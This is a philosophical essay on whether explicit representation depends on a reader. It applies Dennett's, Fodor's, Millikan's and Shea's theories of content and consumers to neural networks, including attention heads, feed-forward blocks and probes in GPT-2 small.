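# Is Explicit Representation Relative to a Reader? Consumer Theories and the Components of Neural Networks

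## What does it mean for a network to represent a proposition explicitly?

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something else and can be right or wrong about it. Cognitive scientists and philosophers of mind use representations to explain how people, animals and machines act on facts that are not in front of them. A system may hold a fact outright, hold other facts that imply it, or just work in a way that suits a world where the fact is true. Philosophers call holding a fact outright explicit representation, but they disagree about what it requires. Some think it depends only on the structure of the state. Others think a state makes a fact explicit only for a component that can extract the fact from it, so we can't say whether a fact is explicit without specifying the component. The dispute matters for language models because researchers sometimes find states in them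 that encode particular facts, without knowing whether any part of the model uses those states.

### Vehicle, content and proposition

Passers-by learn that a shop is open from a card in its window marked OPEN. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, uses standard terms to distinguish the card from what it represents. The marked card is the *vehicle*, the material thing that represents. The *content* is that the shop is open, and the *referent* is the shop itself. A second card in another typeface is a new vehicle with the same content. If the owner goes home and forgets to turn the card round, the vehicle stays the same but its content becomes false.

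In a neural network, the vehicles consist of numbers. The network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that changes during training and then stays fixed. Each unit computes another number, its *activation*, from whatever input the network is processing. A pattern of activations can be a vehicle, and on some views a set of weights can be one too.

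A *proposition* is a content that is true or false as a whole, such as that the shop is open or that dogs have fur. Not all contents are propositions, since a state may stand for dogs, or for fur, without representing any claim about either. This distinction matters when interpreting a network, because a state can respond to mentions of dogs without having the content that dogs have fur.

A state can carry information about a fact without representing it. Fire reliably causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire, but it does not represent fire. Spitzer (2016) uses this example in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* to introduce the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, in which a state represents something only if it has the *function* of carrying information about it. A state can acquire this function through natural selection, learning or design. Without some such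 limit, the term "representation" becomes too broad to be useful. The philosopher William Ramsey complains in *Representation Reconsidered* that many theorists now use it for almost any inner or causally relevant state, which makes a mind that works without representations nearly impossible to describe.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Daniel Dennett's 1982 essay "Styles of Mental Representation" distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation. Dennett used a pocket calculator as an example of the tacit kind, but it can illustrate all three.

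When someone has keyed 17 + 25 into a calculator but not yet pressed the equals key, the calculator holds the two numbers in its circuits and represents them *explicitly*. Dennett's definition, which Chandler (2000) quotes in *On Being Inexplicit*, requires a physically structured object in the functionally relevant place in the system. The object must belong to a system of elements that have an interpretation, and there must be "a provision (a mechanism of some sort) for reading or parsing the formula". The two numbers meet these conditions because the adding circuit takes its inputs from the places where they are stored.

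At the same moment, the calculator represents *implicitly* that the sum is 42. It doesn't hold 42 yet, but what it does hold implies 42, and for Dennett a system implicitly represents whatever its explicit representations logically imply. Chandler doubts that implied content can explain anything a system does until the system derives it, and by then it is explicit.

The calculator always conforms to the rules of addition, but it contains no list of them. Engineers designed its circuitry so that the answers would come out right. Dennett calls this kind of representation *tacit*. In Spitzer's gloss, a tacit representation is the structure that gives a system its know-how, and the system does not use it as a representation at all. If a calculator instead worked from a stored table of sums, its entry for 17 + 25 would be an explicit representation, because the machine would look it up. Someone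 who only pressed the keys could not tell the two calculators apart, so even correct answers do not settle how a system represents what it knows.

Dennett admitted that he had given "tacit" only an "impressionistic, ostensive definition", and the notion has stayed somewhat loose, but it fits some artificial systems well. A programmer once said that a chess program thought it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program represented queens and earliness together. Chandler relates one explanation, from the philosopher Robert Cummins, that the program preferred aggressive moves and preferred to make them with low-ranking pieces. Early in a game those pieces have few aggressive moves, so the queen tended to come out. Lewis Smith, then a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applied the distinction to neural networks in a 2024 post, *the strong feature hypothesis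 could be wrong*. Many researchers suppose that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of their activations. Smith suspects that strong versions of this idea assume a network must be "secretly" explicit, and he sees no need for it to be.

### The classical answer

The best-known account of explicitness comes from the tradition that models the mind on a conventional computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, hold that a "classical" mind of this kind has representational states with combinatorial structure. Its complex symbols are made of simpler symbols, and their meaning depends on the parts and how they are arranged. A token (one physical instance of a symbol) for "cats chase dogs" contains tokens for cats, chasing and dogs, and rearranging them gives "dogs chase cats". A classical system needs "distinct symbolic expressions for each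 state of affairs" that it can represent.

As Steiner puts it, a system represents a content explicitly when a distinctive physical unit, or token, encodes that content through its own syntactic features. *Syntax* here means the token's form, the features a mechanical process can respond to without regard to meaning, as when a computer sorts names by their letters. Fodor claimed that a thought can cause behaviour in virtue of its content only if a token with the right form carries that content, which he summarized as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

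Classicists exempt the mechanism that reads the symbols from the requirement that rules be represented explicitly. If a system had to store every rule as a token and consult it, it would need a further rule for consulting that one, and so on without end. At some point the hardware must operate without consulting a rule, so the reading mechanism is itself tacit in Dennett's sense. The classical account can leave this mechanism in the background because a conventional computer has a processor designed to handle the code, so the question of whether a symbol has a reader doesn't arise.

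Whether the classical criterion applies also depends on how a system stores its contents. Under local storage, vehicles and contents match one to one. Under distributed storage, the vehicle is a pattern over many units, which a classicist can accept so long as the units serve one vehicle at a time and the symbols still combine by the same rules. Under what Steiner calls superpositional storage, the same units carry many contents at once, and the standard example is the weights of a trained network. No unit belongs to any one content, so the classical criterion has nothing to apply to. Chandler mentions a widespread feeling that connection weights should not count as explicit in any case, because the system cannot assess what they encode as true or false or use it in further reasoning.

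### Beliefs and a network with four hidden units

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like certain connectionist models that store information this way, then there are no beliefs. They did not argue that human memory does work like these models. Connectionism is the project of explaining thought by networks of simple units, and eliminativism about a thing is the claim that it does not exist, as chemists came to say of phlogiston.

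The argument depends on a view of belief that Ramsey and colleagues attribute to common sense and call *propositional modularity*. On this view, beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and play a causal role in producing other beliefs and behaviour. People treat beliefs as discrete when they say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They treat beliefs as having meanings when they generalise that people who think snow delays the train, and who learn that it is snowing, will typically expect a delay. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate the causal role with Inspector Clouseau. The butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have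 been enough, but people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he reasoned from.

Older psychological models represent propositions explicitly. In a *semantic network*, each proposition in memory has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete one proposition without changing the others, and can tell whether a given search activated the proposition that cats have paws.

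Ramsey and colleagues contrast these with models in which information is spread widely over the weights and no individual hidden unit (a unit between input and output) has a natural interpretation as a symbol. They add that the modeller must intend the network as a rival account of thinking, because there would be no conflict if it only described how a classical mind is implemented.

They then trained an example network, Network A, to classify sixteen simple propositions as true or false. Ten were true ("Dogs have fur", "Fish have gills") and six were false ("Cats have fins"). The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. A string of sixteen ones and zeros encoded each proposition, with the first eight digits for the animal and the last eight for the property. Training used back-propagation, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts all the weights and *biases* (constants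 added at individual units) to reduce the error at the output. It stopped once the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified two propositions outside its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

Network A in some sense stores the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of it that stores only that information. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, which together produce all sixteen of its answers. Each answer depends on many of these parameters, each of which affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in the network's answer about cats. We ordinarily expect such a question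 to have an answer, as it does for Clouseau.

Network B had the same design and training as Network A, except that a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs", was added to the list. In a semantic network, one could point to the addition. Ramsey and colleagues found many widespread differences between Networks A and B, with no systematic relation to the extra proposition. They also argued that common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a real psychological kind, about which one can make predictions. Networks A and B both store that information, as would indefinitely many others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists, but they argued that these networks form "a chaotically disjunctive set", with no shared feature that a connectionist could state in terms of units and weights.

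The scattered differences between the two networks do not show that the seventeenth proposition has no location of its own. Back-propagation usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different starting points would also differ almost everywhere. Network A by itself is stronger evidence, though it rests on inspection of a tiny model. Ramsey and colleagues accept that the discovery of a hidden, functionally discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, and think it is up to their critics to find one. They rule out activation patterns as candidates mainly because these come and go while beliefs last.

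They searched for a discrete part, which is close to what the classical criterion demands. They did not ask what one part of the network can get from another. The output unit of Network A receives only four numbers from the hidden units, and those are enough for it to get every verdict right.

### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are far larger than Network A, and nearly all of them use a design called the *transformer*. They take in text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient size for illustration, and researchers still often study its internals.

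Whatever GPT-2 small has retained from its training about the capital of France is in its weights, which are the same for every text. Its activations are the vectors (lists of numbers) that it computes from a particular sentence, so they change when the sentence does.

For each token position the model keeps one running vector, which researchers call the *residual stream*. In GPT-2 small it has 768 numbers. It starts as a vector that stands for the token and its place in the text, and it passes through twelve layers. Every layer computes something from the running vector and adds the result to it. If x is the vector at one position, a layer does roughly this:

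x ← x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x ← x + (the feed-forward block's output)

Components only add to the sum, so what one layer contributes stays there for all later layers unless some component cancels it by adding its opposite.

An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of its own to get three much shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j up to i, then scales these scores and converts them into positive weights a(i, j) that add up to one. The head then computes the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ a(i, j) · v(j), and a fourth matrix maps this sum back to the full length of the stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, and the value matrix determines what it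 copies from them. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, whose queries, keys and values have 64 numbers each, so a single head reads only a small part of what a 768-number vector can hold.

The *feed-forward block* works on one position at a time. Like Network A, it has an input, one tier of hidden units and an output, but in GPT-2 small it has 3,072 hidden units and its output is another vector that is added to the stream.

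The *output layer*, or unembedding, comes after the last layer. It is a matrix with one row for each of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final vector is that token's score, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Suppose researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier, on the residual vectors that leave the sixth layer, and the probe can tell from a vector whether the sentence so far is true. The vector then contains that information, but the probe is not part of the model. Dennett's definition called for a provision for reading. A conventional computer has one by design, whereas nobody designed the upper layers of GPT-2 small to use what a probe can find in the lower ones. Looking back on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith described the difficulty as a regress: if a model understands a concept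 by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? An answer has to come from the parts of the model that take in the vector and do something different because of it. Here, a *reader* of a state is any component whose output depends on that state. Whether some readers are also consumers, a stronger term which implies that acting on the state is their job, is a separate question. The vector that leaves the sixth layer still has 72 attention heads, six feed-forward blocks and the output layer ahead of it, each with its own matrices. Which of them, if any, can detect from that vector that the sentence is true?

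## What is a consumer, and does anything inside a trained network count as one?

Most components of GPT-2 small above the sixth layer read most of what that layer writes, in the sense that they depend on it to some degree. But a component can depend on a state without using it as a stand-in for some fact. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed a more demanding notion of a reader in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and "Biosemantics" (1989). In her theory, a *consumer* has the job of acting on a state, and the state's content depends on what must be the case for the consumer to do that job. Millikan wrote mainly about animals and human language, so it isn't obvious how much of the theory applies to a network trained on text by back-propagation.

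### From causes to functions

The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat, so foxes can cause the state in her that cats usually cause. On this theory, the state's content must be "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. Every apparent error turns into a correct representation of something broader. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

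Millikan starts from functions, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. The function can't come from what the gland does now, so Millikan looks to the past. Roughly, a thing's *proper function* is whatever earlier things of its type did that explains why the type survived or spread. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive. A thing can have a function that it is unlikely to perform. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, though few ever do.

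New things can have functions too, derived from the functions of the devices that produce them. Millikan calls these "derived proper functions" (*In Defense of Proper Functions*, 1989). Shea (*Representation in Cognitive Science*, 2018) gives the example of a baby, Zeb, who has an inherited mechanism for learning to recognize faces. When the mechanism learns the face of Zeb's father, Abe, the new state in Zeb's brain has the function of tracking Abe, although natural selection favoured only the mechanism.

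### How a dance comes to mean something

On Millikan's theory, a representation always stands between a *producer*, whose function is to make it, and at least one *consumer*, whose function is to respond to it. Natural selection or individual learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Here the producer and consumers are whole animals, but they can also be parts of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the muscles that shoot out its tongue.

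Honeybees provide the best-known example. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, waggling as it runs in a straight line. How long it waggles correlates with the distance to the nectar, and the direction of the run correlates with the direction of the nectar. Shea supposes, for illustration, that two seconds of vertical waggling correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. Millikan works out the dance's content by starting with its consumers, the bees that watch it. They respond by flying somewhere and foraging there, and this response has the function of getting nectar.

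She then considers the past occasions on which bees responded in this way and so helped their colonies survive and reproduce. She calls an explanation of those successes a *Normal* explanation, with a capital N because the successes may have been rare. *Normal conditions* are the circumstances that the explanation has to mention. Bees that had watched two seconds of vertical waggling flew 400 metres towards the sun and came back with nectar because there was nectar there. The dance therefore represents that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun.

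Other dances sent bees to other places, and a single rule covers them all. If distance grows in proportion to waggling time, which is a simplification, the rule for Shea's figures is:

t seconds of waggling at angle θ to the vertical ↔ nectar 200 × t metres away, at angle θ to the direction of the sun

A bee's dance with a three-second waggle at 40 degrees to the right of the vertical represents nectar 600 metres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. Millikan calls this correspondence a *mapping rule*. She requires each representation to belong to a set of related ones, so that a change in the representation corresponds to a change in what it represents.

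Gravity also had to stay constant for the bees to succeed, but the dance doesn't represent gravity. Interpreters usually say this is because the bees needed gravity whatever the dance, but needed nectar at a particular spot only when they responded to the dance for that spot. Similarly, a very general function, such as helping the hive survive, can't distinguish one dance from another, because every dance has it.

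If a storm has stripped the flowers since the dancer left them, the dance is false, and the bees that follow it fly to the place it represented and find no nectar. Such errors can be common without changing what the dance represents, as long as dances matched the location of nectar often enough in the past for bees to have benefited. Millikan is more lenient here than Dretske, who held that a state carries information about a fact only if the fact is certain given the state and some background conditions.

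Shea, using a strategy he takes from Dennett, argues that a watching bee needs only a causal disposition to fly to a certain place after watching a certain dance. The bee's behaviour, together with the history of that behaviour, *makes* the dance mean what it means, so the bee doesn't have to understand the dance first. If it did, that would start the regress that Smith raised about features in language models. A complex ability can likewise come from simpler parts, and those from simpler parts still, until we reach plain mechanisms. This answer depends on functions being prior to meaning, so it can't be used by someone who thinks a thing has a function only because somebody interprets it as having one.

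### Frog food, or something small and dark?

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its view. Its visual system is the producer of an internal signal, and the mechanisms that catch the prey are the consumer. These mechanisms have the function of feeding the frog. When they fed frogs in the past, the signal coincided with food, so on Millikan's theory the signal means that there is frog food here now. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau similarly holds that the behaviour of vervet monkeys that hear an alarm call determines what would make the call true.

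Karen Neander looked at the producer instead. The frog's eyes and brain can't detect whether a thing is nutritious. They respond to size, darkness and movement, and natural selection can favour a system only for sensitivities it has. So on Neander's view the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. The visual system also responds to the pattern of light on the retina, so she had to explain why the signal doesn't just represent that. She answered that selection favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

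Suppose someone flicks a dark plastic pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. Millikan would count the frog's signal as false, but Neander would count it as true, because the pellet was a small dark thing and the frog was unlucky that it was plastic. Neander's account still allows for error. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, and then the visual system is not responding as it should.

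Neither answer is obviously right, and I suspect that they suit different purposes.

Neander's content fits how vision scientists explain perception, in which the brain registers surface features such as size and movement first. Millikan's content better explains why the frog then snaps, since it has reason to snap at food but not at small dark things as such.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to argue that Millikan's answer has odd consequences. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here, even though a kimu may never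 have met a snorf and would approach a red flag surrounded by snorf. Millikan accepts this result and thinks we should distinguish the property that a state represents from the property that causes it.

Another objection is that consumer theories make contents too specific. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that, for the signal to mean this, the frog's visual system would need the function of producing states that match such a specific condition, and that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries information about it. It isn't clear that this reply works, because where most flies are healthy, a small dark moving thing is also decent evidence of uninfected food. The reply does make content depend partly on the producer, here the visual system, and Millikan rejects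 the common description of her view as one on which only the consumer matters.

Shea would add a requirement on the producer's side. He thinks that even a simple signal must have carried information about the condition it represents during selection. Bee dances show why this is reasonable. If the dances had borne no relation to the location of nectar, some of the bees that watched them would still have found nectar occasionally, but by luck rather than because of the dance.

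### Does training give the parts of a network a job?

To train a language model, a program shows it a passage and compares the probabilities it assigns to the next token with the token that actually comes next. The size of the miss is a number called the *loss*, L. Back-propagation works out how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and the program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

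w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure as a whole is *gradient descent*.

In natural selection, variants compete and the successful ones leave more copies. In gradient descent, there is usually one network with no rivals, and the program calculates which small change would help without trying it out. If functions require competing variants, a trained network might have none. But Shea defines functions more broadly. An output can be a function of a system because it contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems, because feedback strengthened the system's disposition to produce it, because it helped an organism to survive, or because someone designed the system to produce it. Gradient descent seems to fit the feedback condition, since a trained network predicts well because of how its earlier predictions affected the loss. Its engineers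 also built it to predict text, so it has that function by design.

Shea's definition covers the outputs of a whole system, so applying it to an attention head takes another step. Back-propagation helps because it calculates a separate correction for every weight, in proportion to that weight's effect on the loss. It is therefore reasonable to say that a head has the function of doing something if doing it lowered the loss during training and the head does it now for that reason. Some of what a head does will not pass this test, because traces of the random starting weights can survive training and some changes are side effects of others, like the noise of the heart. This makes it harder to show that an effect is a head's function than to show that the head has the effect.

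Training also fits producers and consumers to each other. Suppose that a component with weight u writes a state x, and that later components read x. By the chain rule, the correction to u depends on the product of two quantities:

∂L/∂u = (∂L/∂x) · (∂x/∂u)

The factor ∂L/∂x is how much the loss would change if the state x changed slightly, which depends on the weights of every component between x and the output. So training adjusts the producer according to what its readers do with the state, and adjusts the readers according to the states they receive. If ten heads read the same state, ∂L/∂x adds up the effects through all ten. The bees that follow a dance all respond in much the same way, but the readers of a state in a transformer may each do something different with it.

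Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes an account of representation that doesn't depend on a system's history. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient, though perhaps not all necessary. Yetman also denies that representation depends on success. A map of Toronto is still a map even if its user always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. This example is a problem for theories that tie content to present success, but Millikan ties it to past success. A map drawn for people who hold it correctly keeps its function when someone holds it the wrong way round.

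If training does confer functions, we still have to ask what the states are about. Shea considers someone who has learned the song of a loon, a water bird, just by hearing it. Their brain now completes the song after the first few notes. The learning mechanism has the very general function of finding patterns, so it is hard to say whether the new state's function is to track loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. Language models also learn to complete sequences. They get feedback on every prediction, which gives them a more definite function than the loon-listener has, but the feedback concerns the next token.

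Suppose the training text includes answer sheets, with a statement on each line followed by "True" or "False". A network that could tell true statements from false ones would predict these words better, so training might produce a state that tracks truth and a later component that acts on it. But the predictions succeeded because they matched what the answer sheet's author wrote. Where the author was wrong, a network that tracked the author's opinion would do better than one that tracked the facts. On a strict reading of Millikan, the state means something like "the author will mark this as true", in the way that the kimu's state means that there are no snorf. Developers now usually train language models further on ratings of whole answers. Success then depends on what the raters approve of, which may or may not be closer to the truth. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent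 features of text or features of the wider world. A consumer theory suggests looking for the answer in what made the predictions succeed.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) also think that learning and design can give artificial systems the functions that content requires. They criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models come to organize their inputs in similar ways because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence for it is that pairs of inputs that are similar for one model tend to be similar for another. Landau and Keren object that such a match can't determine what any state represents, for the same reason that causes couldn't determine this in Joan's case. Citing Shea's emphasis on consumers, they think that what a state represents also depends on the downstream parts that use it.

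Shea accepts that animal signals have consumers, but he counts it as an advantage of his theory that it doesn't need consumers to determine content in the brain. Brain areas feed forward, feed back and bypass one another, so it is hard to identify one part that takes in the representations and produces the behaviour. If each layer counts as a consumer of the layer below, its outputs are further representations, and Shea doubts that success can then be defined without circularity. On his account, the system as a whole uses internal states that correlate with its surroundings or mirror their structure.

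Both worries are milder for a transformer. Within one pass, computation runs only from earlier layers to later ones, although any layer can still read directly what a much earlier layer wrote. Success can also be defined without mentioning representations, since the loss compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token. Training adjusts each layer according to its effect on that loss, so we can define good performance for a middle layer without first asking whether its output is a correct representation. However, a layer performs well only in combination with the others, which makes it hard to state the job of any one part.

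### A network without a history

If functions come from history, then something without a history has no functions. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact duplicate of a person. This Swampman walks and talks like the original, but neither natural selection nor learning shaped him. On Millikan's theory, his inner states have no content. Many people find this hard to accept, since a psychologist could predict his behavior as well as anyone else's.

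Millikan replied that our generalizations about people hold because humans are a historical kind with a common ancestry, and that Swampman falls outside it. Shea doesn't think this is enough, because the predictions about Swampman would still be correct. He argues instead that content explains success and failure, and that when Swampman first appears, nothing yet counts as success for him. As soon as Swampman starts learning from feedback and doing things that keep him alive, he acquires functions, and content can come with them.

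A faulty computer could fill a file with random numbers that happen to match all the weights of GPT-2 small. The duplicate would give the same answer as GPT-2 small to every input, and any experiment on its activations would have the same result. Yetman's conditions include nothing about history, so the duplicate would represent whatever GPT-2 small represents. On Millikan's theory, it would have readers but no consumers. Shea's solution doesn't help much, since the weights are fixed and the file isn't an organism. Perhaps the duplicate would acquire a function if engineers tested it, found it useful and kept it for that reason, just as a flat stone becomes a doorstop. A deliberate copy of GPT-2 small differs from the duplicate because its weights got their values from the original's training.

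An untrained transformer, whose matrices still hold random numbers, is a more realistic case. It has about as many readers as a trained one, and its activations carry information about the text, since different tokens start out as different vectors. But no component has ever lowered the loss, so none has the function of acting on any state. Components acquire functions during training, probably gradually and without a definite first moment.

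This limits what experiments on a finished network can establish. They can show which components respond to a state and how altering it changes the output, but they would give the same results for the accidental duplicate. We know that GPT-2 small was trained, but it is harder to find out why a particular head behaves as it does. Copies of the weights from different stages of training help with that.

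### Three tests for a consumer

The discussion so far suggests three tests that a component must pass to count as a consumer of a state. It must take the state as input (the input test), training must have shaped it together with whatever produces the state (the training test), and it must do its job in the normal way only if the state is correct (the success test). Shea's information requirement belongs with the training test, since the state must have carried the relevant information during training.

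Suppose training has produced two attention heads that work as a pair. At each position, a head in an early layer writes a mark that records which token came just before. A head in a later layer attends to positions whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. Take the text "Mrs Abbot closed the shop. Then Mrs". If "Abbot" is a single token, the early head marks it as coming after "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the later head attends to that marked position and copies "Abbot", raising its score as the next token.

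The later head takes the mark as input, and training adjusted the two heads together. The marks also follow a mapping rule, as dances do:

mark for token k at position j ↔ token k stands at position j − 1

If the early head had put the "Mrs" mark on "shop" by mistake, the later head would have copied "shop". That error makes sense given what the mark wrongly represented, just as the bees' wasted flight does. Yetman quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao, who says that if someone alters a representation, the behaviour that depends on it should change in ways that fit its supposed content. Researchers can use this to check the success test in practice. The later head's success also depends on authors repeating names, but it needs that whichever mark it finds, just as the bees need gravity whatever the dance.

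### Pistols, hormones and ants

In a trained network, the input test and the training test exclude very little, because nearly every component takes in the running vector and back-propagation adjusts them all together. Whether a component counts as a consumer therefore depends mostly on the success test. Without it, William Ramsey's complaint about the overuse of "representation" would apply to "consumer" too, because a relay that passes on whatever it gets would count as one and the word would add nothing.

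Critics of Millikan offer two examples. When someone pulls the trigger of a flintlock pistol, a flint strikes steel, and the spark sets off the powder. The spark has a producer and something that responds to it, but it would be strange to say that it represents the trigger pull to the powder. Similarly, the hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin when the blood is too concentrated, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. Vasopressin passes all three tests, because the kidneys have the function of responding in this way, natural selection fitted them to the hypothalamus, and their response does good only if the blood really is too concentrated. Yet we can explain everything that happens by saying that concentrated blood causes the release of the hormone, and we learn nothing more by adding that the hormone *represents* concentrated blood.

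One proposed remedy requires an active consumer. Some ants release a chemical when alarmed, and other ants respond by rushing towards the source. These ants can also turn and run for many other reasons, so the mechanism that detects the alarm is separate from the one that moves the legs. In the kidney, by contrast, the parts that detect vasopressin belong to the mechanism that retains water. If the two mechanisms are separate, there are two things to explain, how the ant runs and how it comes to run at the right time. Talk of representation helps explain the timing. On this proposal, a signal with a producer and a consumer is a representation if the consumer's mechanisms for detecting and acting are separate in this way. Something that lacks this separation may still be a representation for other reasons.

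Philosophers differ about whether the pistol and the hormone are a serious problem. Shea thinks that Millikan's kind of theory may well be right for hormones, which suggests that he accepts vasopressin as a signal. Such a modest notion of representation could be harmless as long as nobody concludes from it that the kidneys think. But how modest the notion is matters when we ask whether a component of a language model *uses* a fact. For that question, a component that resembles the ant is more interesting than one that resembles the kidney.

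### Six candidates inside GPT-2 small

A single weight is the weakest candidate for a consumer. Training has shaped it, and it multiplies an input number by its own value. But that input is usually one of hundreds of numbers in a vector, and the product's effect on the final prediction depends on all the others. No particular condition in the text explains why the weight was useful in the past, so there is nothing for that input to be correct about.

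A single hidden unit in a feed-forward block, often called a neuron, does better. It compares the running vector with a pattern, and the closer the match, the more strongly it adds a fixed vector to the stream. If a unit responded to states that mark a text as French, and what it added raised the scores of French words, it would pass all three tests. Many units, however, respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so it is difficult to say what must be true for them to do their job. Cao raised a similar doubt about real neurons in 2012, arguing that the receiver of a signal needs some flexibility in how it responds, and that a single neuron has little access to information about the world outside the animal. Even the French unit can only add the same vector more or less strongly, so it is closer to the kidney than to the ant.

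Attention heads use some states to direct their attention and copy others. In the example of Mrs Abbot, the later head detects the mark with its query and key matrices, and copies the token with its value and output matrices. These mechanisms are separate, since the copying works the same way whatever led the head to that position. A head is therefore a plausible active consumer of the states that direct its attention, but it acts as a relay for states that it copies without responding to what they are about. Some later component may be the consumer of those states.

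A whole feed-forward block has enough hidden units to respond to many different states in the vector at its position, so it makes little sense to ask whether the block is a consumer without specifying a state. For a given state, one would have to find the units that respond to it and determine what their response contributes. The block can use a fact about an earlier word only after an attention head has brought that fact to the block's position.

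All the later layers together are the closest match to Millikan's picture. They take in the sixth layer's output vector and produce scores for the next token, which the training program can compare with the text. This avoids Shea's circle because the result is the network's behaviour rather than another internal state. It also makes it easier to find separate mechanisms for detecting a state and for acting on it. But identifying such a large consumer is not very informative. The later layers certainly use the sixth-layer vector, but the vector contains many states, and some of them may never have lowered the loss. To establish that the later layers consume a state that tracks whether a sentence is true, researchers would have to show that the layers act on that state in particular, and that doing so helped them to predict text.

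The output layer has the clearest job of any component, which is to give the highest score to the token that comes next. It takes the final vector as input and was trained together with everything below it. On the success test, it can do its job only if the final vector is right about which token is likely, so it is a good candidate for the consumer of states with contents like "the next word is probably *Abbot*". But it detects a state and acts on it in one multiplication, which makes it as passive as the kidney. It also uses everything in the final vector only to raise or lower the scores of tokens. The final vector may still contain what the sixth layer wrote, but even if that tracks whether the sentence is true, the output layer can use it only as far as it lines up with the rows for particular words.

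## Is explicitness a feature of the state or a relation to its reader?

Suppose that a vector in GPT-2 small tracks whether the sentence so far is true, and that a feed-forward block in the next layer can detect this but the output layer can't. Two views, named by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1990) in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, differ on whether the vector represents the sentence's truth explicitly. On the *structural view*, explicitness is a feature of the state itself, so the vector has it or lacks it whatever the other components can do. On the *process view*, explicitness depends on how readily something can get at the information, so the vector may represent the sentence's truth explicitly for the block but not for the output layer.

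### Fodor's intrinsic properties

An *intrinsic* property is one that a thing has regardless of how it relates to anything else. A banknote's size is intrinsic, but its value isn't, because that depends on people accepting it. Steiner quotes Fodor's definition of explicit representation as "representation by intrinsic properties of a situation". The situation is usually the presence of a symbol token, and the intrinsic properties are the token's syntactic features. Fodor expected this idea to succeed or fail along with his view that mental states have their effects because of their form.

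On Fodor's view, a representation stays explicit even if the system can no longer use it in the same way. If someone cuts the wire between a calculator's memory and its adding circuit, the digits in memory stay the same, so the calculator still represents the number explicitly, although it can no longer add it to anything. This view has some appeal, since a letter is just as clear before anyone opens it.

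The intrinsic features of a token are harder to identify. Suppose the memory holds the digits 10. A circuit that works in binary treats them as two, and a circuit that works in decimal treats them as ten. Nobody could tell which numeral the memory contains by examining the memory alone. In a passage that Steiner quotes, the philosopher Stephen Stich held more generally that a brain state belongs to a syntactic category because of how it interacts causally with other states, not because of its shape. Steiner thinks Fodor came close to conceding this when he allowed, in a footnote, that any property by which symbols obey causal laws could serve as a syntactic property.

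If Stich is right, the structural view already depends on readers to some extent. A structuralist can still say that the organization of the whole system fixes the syntax, so explicitness doesn't vary from one component to the next.

### How much work does the reader have to do?

Dennett's definition partly supports each side, since it requires both a structured object and a mechanism for reading it. Kirsh gave priority to the reading. He thought that our idea of explicitness comes from printed words, which have a visible location and a definite meaning, keep that meaning when moved, and can be understood directly by anyone who knows the language. Brain states may have few of these properties. On his account, explicitness depends on how quickly a system can get the information and use it.

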